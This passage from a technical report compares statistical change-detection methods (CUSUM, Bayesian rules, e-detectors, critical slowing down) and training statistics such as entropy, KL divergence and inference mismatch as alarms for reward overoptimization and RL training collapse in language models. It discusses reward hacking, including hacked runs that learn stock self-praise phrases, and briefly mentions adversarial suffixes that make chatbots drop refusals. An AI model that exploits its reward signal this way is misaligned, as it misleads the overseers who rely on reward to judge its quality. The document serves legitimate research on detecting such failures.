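The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making false alarms ten times rarer adds only a fixed number of steps. But the evidence per step is proportional to the square of the shift, so halving the shift cuts the evidence to a quarter. Veeravalli and Banerjee plot a series whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at step 500, a change too small to see by eye. Their detector took around 500 more steps to find it. CHERRL's six hacked runs all had their reference onset before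 step 500, so an alarm with that delay would be of little use in such runs.

These results assume that a late alarm is worse than an early one but still useful. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* warns that they may not suit cases where detection outside a limited window is too late. Training is often such a case, because an alarm is no longer useful once the run has ended or evaluators have seen the decline. For developers with a given window, the probability that the alarm sounds within it is a better measure than the average delay.

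### A worked example

The documentation for the SAS statistics package lists average run lengths (the mean number of steps to an alarm) for one-sided CUSUM charts on independent, normally distributed readings. The table gives them for four settings, by the size of the shift in standard deviations.

| $k$ | $h$ | No shift | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 737 | 84 | 28.8 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
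| 0.5 | 5 | 931 | 142 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2,553 | 251 | 51.3 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 716 | 206 | 68.2 | 13.4 | 3.3 |

With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the chart gives a false alarm about every 930 steps and detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 10 steps. A Shewhart chart with the same false-alarm rate would need a limit of 3.07 standard deviations and would take about 52 steps to detect the same shift.

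The wait for a false alarm averages 930 steps but varies widely, so one can still occur in a healthy run of 500 steps. If false alarms are equally likely at every step, the chance of at least one in such a run is $1 - e^{-500/931}$, or roughly 40%. Reducing that chance to 5% requires an average wait of about 9,700 steps. This means raising the threshold to about 7.3, which increases the delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift from 10 steps to about 15.

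Watching more statistics produces more false alarms. Twenty independent charts with these settings together raise a false alarm about every 47 steps, so a healthy run of 500 steps would almost certainly set one off. Keeping the joint chance of a false alarm at 5% requires a threshold above 10 on every chart, which results in a detection delay of about 21 steps. That delay is modest when the shift is large. Statistics from one run tend to move together, so the joint rate would probably be lower than calculated here. A developer who doesn't know which way a statistic will move needs a chart in each direction, which cuts the interval between false alarms from 931 steps to 465.

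Small shifts are much harder to detect. After a shift of 0.25 standard deviations, the average reading is still below an allowance of 0.5, so the sum tends to fall back toward zero. The alarm then goes off only when noise produces a run of high readings, which takes 142 steps on average. A smaller allowance helps, but even with $k = 0.25$ the alarm takes 84 steps, about twice the lead that Beigi and colleagues measured for their probes. The alarm can therefore come too late to be useful even when a weak signal is real and starts early.

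### Adding a prior

CUSUM makes no use of any expectation about when the change will come. Albert Shiryaev's Bayesian rule does. In its standard form, the change has the same probability $\rho$ of happening at each step if it hasn't happened already. The monitor keeps a running probability $p_n$ that the change has occurred. At each new reading it first adds the chance that the change has just happened, and then applies Bayes' rule with the likelihood ratio $L = f_1(x_{n+1})/f_0(x_{n+1})$:

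$$\tilde p = p_n + (1-p_n)\,\rho, \qquad p_{n+1} = \frac{\tilde p\,L}{\tilde p\,L + 1 - \tilde p}$$

The alarm sounds when $p_n$ passes a fixed level. If the level is 95% and the prior is right, the chance of an alarm before the change is at most 5%. Shiryaev proved that a rule of this form has the shortest average delay for a given chance of a premature alarm. In simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee, with a one-standard-deviation shift and $\rho = 0.01$, the average delay was 8.9 steps when 5.9% of alarms were premature, and 13.9 steps when 0.6% were.

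The prior fits training poorly, though. A constant chance of change per step implies that every run will eventually overoptimize, but some runs stay healthy to the end. *SimHack*'s repeated runs also show that onsets cluster around a typical step that depends on the recipe. A team with many earlier runs could instead use its measured onsets and reserve some probability for no change, but that prior would be only as good as the match between the old and new recipes.

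With a very uninformative statistic, the rule becomes a timer that goes off once the prior alone makes the change probable enough. For $\rho = 0.01$ and a 5% limit on premature alarms, that happens at about step 300. The step count contributes about 0.01 nats of evidence per step, so a statistic that shifts by less than about 0.14 standard deviations adds less evidence than the step count does.

### E-detectors

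Lorden's proof rests on a way of building a change detector out of ordinary hypothesis tests, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of his work, describes. E-detectors use a similar construction with tests that need far fewer assumptions. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, require only a non-negative number $L_n$ at each step whose average, given everything seen before, is at most 1 as long as the process is healthy. The detector then updates

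$$M_n = L_n\,(M_{n-1} + 1), \qquad M_0 = 0$$

and raises an alarm when $M_n$ reaches $\gamma$. The average run length is then at least $\gamma$.

This follows from considering a gambler who, at every step, bets one new dollar, plus all earlier winnings, that the process is no longer healthy. While the process is healthy, the bets don't gain money on average, so the gambler's expected total is at most the number of new dollars bet, which equals the number of steps. The total is at least $\gamma$ when the alarm sounds, so a healthy process must run for at least $\gamma$ steps on average before a false alarm. The argument doesn't require independent readings or a constant healthy distribution.

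The method suits quantities with known limits. Shin and colleagues applied it to the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning and losing margins, assuming only that no margin exceeded 80 points. They defined the normal state as an average margin of −1 or worse and set the average run length to at least 1,000 games, more than ten seasons. The detector found the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned. Token entropy also has a known limit, set by the size of the vocabulary. A developer could define a healthy run as one whose expected entropy stays above some floor, even if it varies widely above that floor.

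The guarantee makes detection somewhat slower. In the worked example, $h = 5$ corresponds to a likelihood ratio of $e^5$, or about 148, so the general theorem guarantees only 148 steps between false alarms, although the true figure is 931. Guaranteeing 931 would require a threshold of about 6.8, which would lengthen the detection delay from 10 steps to 14. Shin and colleagues' method can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, which matters more to someone supervising a single run. But the delay then typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

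Someone still has to define what counts as healthy. If useful learning pushes entropy below the floor, the detector will report a real change in entropy that is unrelated to overoptimization. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) relaxes one part of this requirement by allowing the set of possible distributions before the change to overlap with the set after it. A monitor can then look for a shift from one unknown level to another, but this is of limited help in a training run because the level also shifts in healthy runs.

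### Why training data break the usual assumptions

Successive readings in a training run are rarely independent, because each policy differs only slightly from the one before it and trainers often make several updates on the same batch of answers. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) cites many studies in which charts designed for independent data gave seriously misleading results on correlated data.

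Suppose each noise value lasts for two steps, so every reading appears twice. A chart with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 6$ then behaves like one with $h = 3$ that receives half as many readings. According to the SAS tables, that chart gives a false alarm every 118 readings, or 235 steps. On independent data, the original chart would give one every 2,553 steps.

The healthy mean is also unknown at the start of a run, and estimating it takes time. An estimate from 16 independent steps has a standard error of 0.25 standard deviations. About one time in six, the estimate will be off by at least that much in the direction that triggers alarms, and the chart from the worked example will then give a false alarm every 142 steps or more often. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 standard deviations takes 400 independent steps, but hacking in CHERRL began as early as step 68.

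When data are not normally distributed, a CUSUM chart's actual average run length can differ greatly from the intended one, according to *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009). This is a concern for any training statistic with occasional large spikes.

Drift is the most serious problem because it leaves the detector without a constant baseline. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, the KL divergence grew even while the gold reward was still rising, and entropy and activation norms can also move steadily as a model learns. If a statistic rises by 0.01 standard deviations per step in a healthy run, a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ would raise an alarm at step 82, even without noise. A harmful trend with the same slope would raise it at the same step, so the alarm could not distinguish between the two.

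CUSUM works on a language model's entropy when the baseline is stable. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, used it to find adversarial suffixes, strings that attackers append to a request to make a chatbot drop its refusals. They standardized the entropy at each token of the user's message against the entropies of the chatbot's fixed instructions. On one model, 79.6% of the alarms fell inside the suffix. But their series covers the tokens of a single prompt, with the model's parameters frozen, whereas training changes the parameters at every step and the baseline with them.

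### Repairs and what they cost

One way to handle correlated readings is to predict each reading from the previous ones and monitor the prediction errors, or residuals. In the simplest model, a share $\varphi$ of each deviation from the mean carries over to the next step. Polunchenko and Raghavan note that if $\varphi$ is known and only the mean changes, using residuals reduces the problem to the case of independent readings, where the usual CUSUM theory applies.

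The repair removes false evidence, but also much of the signal. *Model based Level Shift Detection in Autocorrelated Data Streams* (Larsen, Stockmarr and colleagues, 2019) shows that only the first residual after a shift contains the full shift. The predictions then adapt to the new level, so each later residual contains only a fraction $1 - \varphi$ of the shift. Relative to the noise in the residuals, a lasting shift of one standard deviation shrinks to 0.58 when $\varphi = 0.5$ and to 0.23 when $\varphi = 0.9$. The detection delay is then closer to those in the 0.5 and 0.25 columns of the table, some tens of steps instead of ten.

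To deal with drift, a developer can compare a run with earlier healthy ones. At each step, the monitor subtracts the healthy runs' mean at that step and divides by their standard deviation, which removes any trend the runs share. But runs also differ in lasting ways. Roughly one healthy run in six would be at least one standard deviation above the mean, and if it stayed there, a CUSUM would soon flag it even though it is healthy.

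It is safer to calibrate on whole runs. The developer records the highest CUSUM value in each of $n$ further healthy runs and uses the largest as the threshold. If a new run is healthy and comparable, its chance of exceeding the threshold is $1/(n+1)$. This rule works despite correlation, skew and drift, but limiting the false-alarm risk to 5% takes 19 healthy runs, and 1% takes 99. Someone must also evaluate all of those runs to confirm that they are healthy. Although the statistic needs almost no compute per step, setting the threshold may take more work than the evaluations the statistic was supposed to replace. Calibration is therefore worthwhile only for a recipe that the team will use many times, and a change of reward model or dataset may require new runs.

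Monitoring the rate of change needs fewer past runs. A steady drift has a constant slope, so it doesn't set off an alarm for changes in slope, but a drift that speeds up can. But noise affects a slope much more than a level. If the readings are independent, the slope of a line fitted to the last $w$ steps has a standard error of about $\sqrt{12/w^3}$ standard deviations per step. With a 50-step window this is about 0.01, so if a drift doubled from 0.01 to 0.02, the increase would be only one standard error. A 100-step window would make the increase nearly three standard errors, but the window would have to fill with new data first. The method also misses a slow decline that never accelerates.

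Thresholds can also come from simulation. Larsen and colleagues fit a model to healthy data, generate artificial series from it, and count the steps until the chart gives a false alarm. They repeat this with different thresholds until the average number of steps, called the average run length, matches the target. The precision depends on the number of alarms counted. With 100 alarms, the 95% confidence interval for the average run length extends from 17% below the estimate to 23% above it. Simulating alarms takes little compute, but every mistake in the fitted model carries over to the results. Checking the result on real data is slower. At one false alarm per 930 steps, a team would need about 19 healthy runs of 500 steps to see ten false alarms, and the interval would still extend from about 0.6 to 2.1 times the estimate.

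### Predicting a change before it happens

CUSUM and related methods detect changes that have already happened. If a statistic shifts only when the true reward peaks, the alarm will always come after the peak, and it will be early only if evaluators take even longer to see the decline. Suppose they see it 100 steps after the peak. With a shift of one standard deviation at the peak, the CUSUM in the worked example would raise the alarm about 90 steps before the evaluators saw the decline, but with a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, it would raise the alarm 42 steps after they did.

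A prediction would come before the peak. The best-known candidate for a general method is critical slowing down, which researchers have looked for in lakes, climate records and the human brain. As some systems approach a tipping point, the forces that return them to equilibrium weaken and they recover more slowly from small disturbances. A simple model is

$$x_{t+1} = \varphi\,x_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{1-\varphi^2}$$

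where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Here $\varphi$ is the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between one reading and the next. As recovery slows, $\varphi$ approaches 1 and the variance grows. A rise in $\varphi$ from 0.5 to 0.9 roughly quadruples the variance. Both numbers can therefore give warning while the average has barely moved.

The theory of critical slowing down applies only to certain transitions. *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (Pavithran and Sujith, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of tipping. Critical slowing down precedes the kind in which slowly changing conditions bring the system to a bifurcation, where its equilibrium loses stability. In the other two kinds, which can occur without warning, a large random disturbance pushes the system out of a stable state, or conditions change too fast for the system to follow.

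Their own experiment favored the method. They sent air through a tube with an electrically heated mesh and raised the voltage until the tube broke into loud oscillation. Autocorrelation rose well before the oscillation began, but variance rose only at about its onset. The warning time also shrank as they raised the voltage faster, and at very fast rates it might be too short to act on.

Variance and autocorrelation can even fall before a collapse. Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019), in *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, simulated a population in a shrinking habitat. The range of population sizes from which it could recover narrowed while the pull toward equilibrium grew stronger, so variance and autocorrelation fell by more than half before the population collapsed. An observer looking for critical slowing down would have concluded that the population was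 becoming more stable.

Results on historical data are mixed. *Learning from the past* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) examined twelve abrupt transitions in sea sediments, ice cores and the building activity of Pueblo societies. Variance rose before nine of them and autocorrelation before seven. If each trend were equally likely to go up or down, nine or more of the twelve would rise 7% of the time, and seven or more 39% of the time. A classifier trained on earlier transitions in the same records gave a rising signal before all twelve, which suggests that knowledge of the particular system is more useful than a universal warning sign.

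The clearest documented failure of critical slowing down as a warning sign is in epilepsy, where several studies had reported it before seizures. Wilkat, Rings and Lehnertz (2019), in *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures*, checked this in 2,056 hours of recordings from electrodes inside the brains of 28 patients, who had 105 seizures. They compared the hours before seizures with the rest of the recordings, then repeated the comparison with 19 sets of shuffled seizure times. Only about a seventh of the recording sites gave a stronger result for the real times than for any of the shuffled sets, and most of those sites showed faster recovery, not slower. Both indicators also followed the daily cycle of sleep and waking, which could easily be mistaken for a warning in a short recording.

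None of these experiments involved fine-tuning, and the method may not carry over to it. The optimizer keeps moving a model during training, so the model is not resting near an equilibrium. More fundamentally, the updates depend on the proxy reward and not on the true reward, so training does not have to become unstable when the true reward peaks. There may therefore be no tipping point, and no slowing down ahead of one.

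The sudden spread of an exploit is a better candidate, because each success makes the exploit more common and gives the policy more chances to be rewarded for it. Even there, rising variance would be hard to interpret, because variance also rises as the exploit becomes more common, even if recovery does not slow. If a share $q$ of answers uses the exploit, random sampling alone gives whether an answer uses it a variance of $q(1-q)$, which grows about sixteenfold as $q$ rises from 1% to 20%.

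A change in autocorrelation is hard to detect in short runs. Distinguishing 0.5 from 0.7 by about 2.5 standard errors takes two separate windows of roughly 200 steps each, but four of CHERRL's six hacked runs reached their reference onset before step 400. A more direct test would be to disturb training slightly at several points, for example with a few unusual batches, and measure how long the statistic takes to return to its previous course. Slower recovery before hacking, but not at the same steps in healthy runs, would be evidence of critical slowing down.

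## Output entropy, logit scale and KL divergence

A developer has to choose which series to monitor, because detection theory takes that choice as given. The easiest to obtain are entropy, KL divergence and logit scale (how far apart the policy's scores for different tokens are). All three come from the policy's output probabilities, which every run already computes.

### How logit scale affects entropy

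Trainers usually log entropy as an average over all the tokens in a batch of answers:

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} H_t$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch and $H_t$ is the entropy of the policy's prediction at position $t$. A simple measure of logit scale is the standard deviation of the logits at one position, which a trainer can average over positions in the same way:

$$\sigma_z = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}(z_i - \bar z)^2}$$

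$V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\bar z$ is the mean logit. Subtracting the mean removes any constant added to all the logits, since such a constant has no effect on the output. But this measure weights all tokens equally, including the tens of thousands the policy would never write, so it can change while the output stays almost the same.

Suppose training multiplies a fixed set of logits $u_i$ by a factor $s$ and changes nothing else. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, give the derivative of entropy with respect to each logit as $-p_i(\log p_i + H)$. Adding up the effects of all the logits as $s$ grows gives

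$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -s\,\mathrm{Var}_p(u)$$

The variance weights each token by its current probability. It is never negative, so a larger scale never raises entropy.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. The variance of the logits under these probabilities is 0.42, so raising all the logits by 1% lowers entropy by about 0.004 nats. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 87%, 12% and 2% and lowers entropy to 0.44 nats, but the tokens keep the same ranking. A user could undo the change by doubling the sampling temperature, which divides the logits before the softmax.

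Entropy can therefore fall by nearly half without any change in the model's ranking of answers. The policy just gives its top answer more often. This sharpening raises the proxy reward, but it raises the true reward only if the top answer is actually the best one, and lowers it if that answer only looks good to the reward model. Entropy is 0.44 nats in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

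Entropy can also stay the same when the policy's preferences reverse. If training changed the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 0, 1 and 2, the least likely token would become the most likely, but entropy would still be 0.83 nats. The KL divergence would be 1.15 nats, compared with 0.12 for the doubling, though it can't show whether the newly preferred token is better or worse than the old one.

Entropy may still react to overoptimization, because many exploits are stock phrases, like the self-praise in CHERRL, and a policy that has learned such a phrase writes it with little uncertainty. If answers of 200 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5 nats per token, and the policy starts appending a stock closing of 100 tokens at 0.05 nats per token, the average falls to 0.35. However, a fixed format that users want would lower the average by just as much.

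### What pushes entropy up or down

The derivative that Chen and colleagues use also explains why entropy usually falls in training. Reinforcing a token tends to lower entropy if the token's surprise, $-\log p$, is smaller than the current entropy, and to raise it if the surprise is larger. In the three-token example, the entropy is 0.83 nats, and the top two tokens have surprises of 0.41 and 1.41 nats. Rewarding the top token therefore lowers entropy, while rewarding the second raises it. Penalizing them has the opposite effects. Because the policy mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, rewards tend to make those tokens even more probable, which lowers entropy.

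Experiments by Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, support this account. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with GRPO on about 17,000 problems and found that tokens with positive advantages were the main cause of the fall in entropy.

The clipping rule can reverse the trend, however. By default, GRPO stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by 20% since the policy generated the batch. Jin and colleagues found that entropy fell under this limit but rose when they raised the limit to 28%. Making more updates on each batch amplified the change in both cases. Smaller training sets led to lower entropy, yet a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on all 17,000. An entropy threshold chosen for one training setup may therefore be useless for another,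 even with the same base model and reward.

### KL divergence as an alarm

Trainers can estimate the KL divergence from the answers that the policy samples:

$$\hat D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_{m,t}\mid x_m, y_{m,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{m,t}\mid x_m, y_{m,<t})}$$

$M$ is the number of answers, and the inner sum runs over the tokens of one answer. Some trainers log the average per token instead. Half a nat per token is 100 nats for a 200-token answer and 2,000 nats for a 4,000-token chain of reasoning, so a KL limit can only be interpreted if it is specified as per token or per answer.

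Even with the unit fixed, the true reward peaks at different KL divergences in different setups. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the peak moved with the size of the reward model, and the number of preference comparisons matters too. The peak also depends on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimize. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that PPO also reaches much higher divergences than best-of-n, so a KL budget taken from best-of-n would stop a PPO run far too early. Best-of-n would never reach a budget taken from PPO.

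The methods differ because changes unrelated to the reward also increase KL. If a policy changes only its punctuation, and this adds 0.1 nats per token, KL rises by 20 nats over a 200-token answer while the quality of the answer stays the same. Best-of-n makes fewer such changes, since it moves probability only toward answers that the proxy scores highly.

A KL penalty makes the divergence even harder to interpret. The divergence then tends to level off where the penalty balances the incentive to increase reward, so a threshold taken from a run without a penalty may never be reached. Lambert's textbook also says that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given divergence, but Gao and colleagues found no such benefit in their setting.

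In one set of experiments, policy size barely changed the KL at which true reward peaked, so a KL limit might carry over to a policy of a different size if nothing else changes. A KL limit also accounts for training speed, because a run with a higher learning rate reaches it in fewer steps, whereas an alarm set for step 1,000 would not adjust. But without a KL penalty, divergence grows steadily in healthy runs too, so across repeated runs of one recipe a KL threshold is little more informative than a step count. Sudden jumps are more informative. According to Lambert's textbook, researchers follow KL closely partly because a very large value can reveal a bug or a broken model.

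### Entropy and performance

The best-known claim about entropy makes a fall look like good news. As Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recount in *No Free Lunch*, Cui and colleagues (2025) fitted the following law to runs in which a program checks the answers:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

$R$ is the model's performance, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted coefficients. With $a$ positive, performance improves as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b - a$ at zero entropy. A fall in entropy from 0.4 to 0.1 nats brings 79% of the improvement that was still possible at 0.4. An alarm on falling entropy would therefore go off while performance was improving. The curve has no turning point, so it can't be used to predict where the true reward will peak.

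*ReToolSQL* (2026) trained Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, without a KL penalty to write database queries. Entropy fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 in the first 40 steps, and accuracy then leveled off. A second run started with a small KL penalty and removed it by step 80. Entropy stayed higher, and accuracy kept improving. Low entropy in the first run was a sign of stalled learning rather than falling quality. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that gives one theoretical reason for the stall. The norm of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy, so a nearly deterministic policy has little left to learn from.

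The law does not hold everywhere. If performance depended only on entropy, as the law describes, the rank correlation between the two would be −1 on every test. Jin and colleagues measured this correlation on seven benchmarks, using both average accuracy over 64 attempts and the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts.

| Benchmark | Correlation with average accuracy | Correlation with share solved at least once |
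|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (instruction following) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Only the correlation for average accuracy on the coding benchmark is close to −1, although the model trained only on mathematics. For instruction following, the sign of the correlation depends on the performance measure. Jin and colleagues also tried adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level. Entropy then stayed near that level, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than in the run without the bonus. A model can therefore improve with or without a lasting fall in entropy. The correlations come from one model whose reward was correctness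 itself, so they are evidence of how entropy behaves during useful learning but not during overoptimization.

The calibration results come closer to showing a harm that the reward curve misses. After training, the model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and incorrect answers, and the gap between the two narrowed. Across four runs with different entropy coefficients, models with lower entropy were more overconfident. A checker that rewards only correct answers doesn't discourage this overconfidence, which misleads anyone who relies on the model's confidence. A consistent ordering across four runs is better evidence than a trend within one, but the comparison is between finished models, so it doesn't establish whether entropy fell before calibration worsened.

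*No Free Lunch* reports a clear case of overoptimization in which confidence was itself the proxy. Base models were trained on mathematics problems with rewards for low entropy or closely related measures, without being told whether their answers were correct. For most of them, accuracy rose for about 20 steps and then declined, eventually below its starting level. The early gains came mainly from following the requested format, not from better reasoning. Words that often mark a step in an argument, such as "but" and "wait", became rarer as training continued. The reward pushed entropy down both while accuracy rose and while it fell, so the direction of entropy could not have distinguished the two phases. Qwen2.5-Math, however, kept improving under the same kind of reward.

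Entropy can also stay roughly level while a model overoptimizes. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model trained in successive rounds. From the second round to the fourth, the average internal reward rose from 0.38 to 0.66 while scores on external tasks collapsed. Entropy at the end of those rounds was 1.20, 1.28 and 1.17 nats. Entropy was lowest, at 0.23 nats, in the first round, before the internal reward and the external scores diverged. An alarm set to trigger below 0.3 nats would therefore have gone off falsely in that round and missed the later decline. This evidence comes from one series of rounds with one model.

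### When entropy rises and training collapses

A developer who watches only for low entropy can miss a reward collapse in which entropy rises. In *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, on mathematics and question answering, with settings prone to instability. In all four combinations of model and dataset they examined, the reward collapsed and entropy rose sharply at about the same time. They count a step as the start of a collapse if the reward drops below half its value within the next 50 steps and stays there for at least 10. By this rule, the collapses began around steps 160, 200, 360 and 600.

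They then tested whether entropy growth contributes to the collapse. Using a formula similar to the one behind Chen and colleagues' rule, they estimated how each token's update would change entropy and discarded the updates that would raise it most. All four runs then stayed stable until the researchers stopped them. When they also discarded the updates that would lower entropy most, the runs collapsed sooner than with no filter. For Gemma3-4B on one set of mathematics problems, the collapse came at about step 250 instead of about step 500. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation, but they do not show that entropy gives advance warning, because entropy and reward changed at about the same step.

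These runs show training collapse rather than overoptimization, because the proxy reward itself falls. The common term "entropy collapse" makes the two easy to confuse. It means only that entropy has dropped to a low level, and the proxy and true rewards may both still be rising.

A collapse can also happen when nothing is wrong with the reward. Large training systems typically use one program to generate answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Both use the same parameters, but they do the arithmetic in a different order and with limited precision, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this difference training–inference mismatch or discrepancy. It means the policy learns from answers sampled with slightly different probabilities than the ones used to compute its updates.

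*Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect of the discrepancy between the probabilities computed by the generation and training programs. It compares two training runs of a 30-billion-parameter model, one with an ordinary generation program and one with a program that reproduced the training program's probabilities exactly. The ordinary run improved until step 280, then its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its validation reward from 0.293 to 0.067. The run without the discrepancy kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and a validation reward of 0.534. The discrepancy was a cause of the collapse in this case, which makes it a natural candidate for an early warning sign. But the training reward fell along with the validation reward, so anyone watching the training reward would have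 noticed the problem.

### The discrepancy as an early sign

The strongest claim for the discrepancy comes from Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking*. For each token they divide the training program's probability by the generation program's:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{infer}}(y_t)}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ would always be 1 if the two programs agreed. The statistic is the standard deviation of $\rho_t$ over all the tokens in a training step, which takes little extra computation if the system already records both probabilities. The paper reports that it often indicates an impending collapse earlier than entropy or the gradient norm does.

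Most of the experiments used a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many specialized subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can send a token to a different subnetwork and change its probability considerably. In one comparison, the discrepancy rose 87% in this model, from 0.0142 to 0.0266. Over the same number of updates, it rose only 2%, from 0.0106 to 0.0108, in a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. The dense model would therefore probably never reach a threshold that suits the mixture-of-experts model.

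The evidence for "earliest" is also limited, resting mainly on plots from runs in which the researchers deliberately gave improbable tokens too much weight in the updates. Early in those runs, the discrepancy was visibly rising while entropy and the gradient norm still looked normal. The plots give no threshold, lead time in steps or false-alarm rate. The researchers had also shown that giving improbable tokens 20% more weight was enough to drive up the discrepancy, while random changes in weight with no overall bias had no such effect. Faults with other causes may show up first in another statistic. Entropy fell in some of their unstable runs and surged in others, so an entropy alarm would need to detect both rises and falls.

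In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a dense model, on mathematics and found that the discrepancy gave no early warning. Their measure of it, based on each answer's total log-probability, began to climb at around step 300, just when validation accuracy collapsed. The earlier sign was answer length, which jumped from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100. Numerical differences can accumulate more in longer answers. The researchers prove that the resulting gradient error is at most proportional to the square of the length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold.

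*Beyond Precision* used the jump in answer length to decide when to start lowering the learning rate, and the runs stayed stable. That is a practical success for a statistic that needs no extra computation. But longer answers can also mean the model has learned to reason more thoroughly, and the paper acknowledges that extra length may improve performance. The jump appeared at both model sizes tested, so there were no runs without it for comparison.

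Averages can also hide the few tokens where the trouble begins. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a model that handles several kinds of media, traces many failed answers to one or a few tokens that the generation and training programs give very different probabilities. The generation program might give such a token a probability above 0.4 and the training program only 0.01, while the probabilities for the other tokens in the answer differ by about 0.001. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, one gap of 0.4 raises the average gap only from 0.001 to 0.0014. The researchers therefore counted the answers that contained at least one gap above 0.4. This count rose together with entropy and the gradient norm, and the proxy reward then declined.

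### Practitioners' thresholds

Verma's field guide gives the most specific advice on thresholds. It recommends tracking entropy, KL divergence, the gradient norm, the share of badly formatted outputs, and both the average and spread of rewards. Verma says these metrics usually give warning 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. He suggests acting when entropy stays below 0.10 nats for about ten consecutive steps, and keeping KL divergence below around 0.5. He describes these limits as starting points and advises readers to measure their own. His chapter on dashboards gives no false-alarm rate.

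Independent noise would rarely trigger the ten-step rule. Even if healthy entropy hovered exactly at the floor, so that half of all readings fell below it, ten low readings in a row would occur only about once in 2,000 steps. But a steady decline triggers the rule whether or not the decline is harmful, because entropy stays below the floor. In the unpenalized run from *ReToolSQL*, entropy reached 0.10 around step 40 and stayed low, so the alarm would have sounded around step 50, when accuracy was already leveling off.

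Verma's own runs also suggest that the floor does not transfer well. In the first version of his search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps and learning stalled. In the fifth version, entropy fell by a similar amount, from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats, while accuracy on two question sets improved by 8.4 and 5.6 percentage points. He describes low entropy in a later group of runs as "productive sharpening" and advises reading entropy together with validation scores.

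Verma's entropy floor can also miss a real collapse. In the fifth round of *Deep Research as Rubric*, the policy began to write four almost identical answers to each prompt, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. The internal reward averaged only 0.19 in that round, but entropy never fell below 0.69 nats, nearly seven times the floor.

The event that each sign predicts matters more than the exact numbers. Most of the signs researchers have proposed concern training collapse.

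| Source | Sign | What follows | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verma | Entropy and other dashboard panels | The proxy reward breaks down | 30–100 steps |
| Dong and colleagues | Growing discrepancy | Training collapses | Ahead of entropy and gradient norm, no figure in steps |
| *Beyond Precision* | Growing discrepancy | Training collapses | None |
| *Beyond Precision* | Jump in answer length | Training collapses | About 200 steps |
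| YSS and colleagues | Sharp rise in entropy | The proxy reward collapses | No clear lead |
| *Deep Research as Rubric* | Jump in polarization | External scores collapse while the proxy reward rises | One round |

A sign that the proxy reward will fall is no evidence about a run in which it keeps rising. An alarm could catch every collapse and still go off equally often in healthy and overoptimized runs, so it would not help distinguish them. Dong and colleagues similarly distinguish reward hacking, which exploits a flaw in the checker, from the distortion of token weights that they study.

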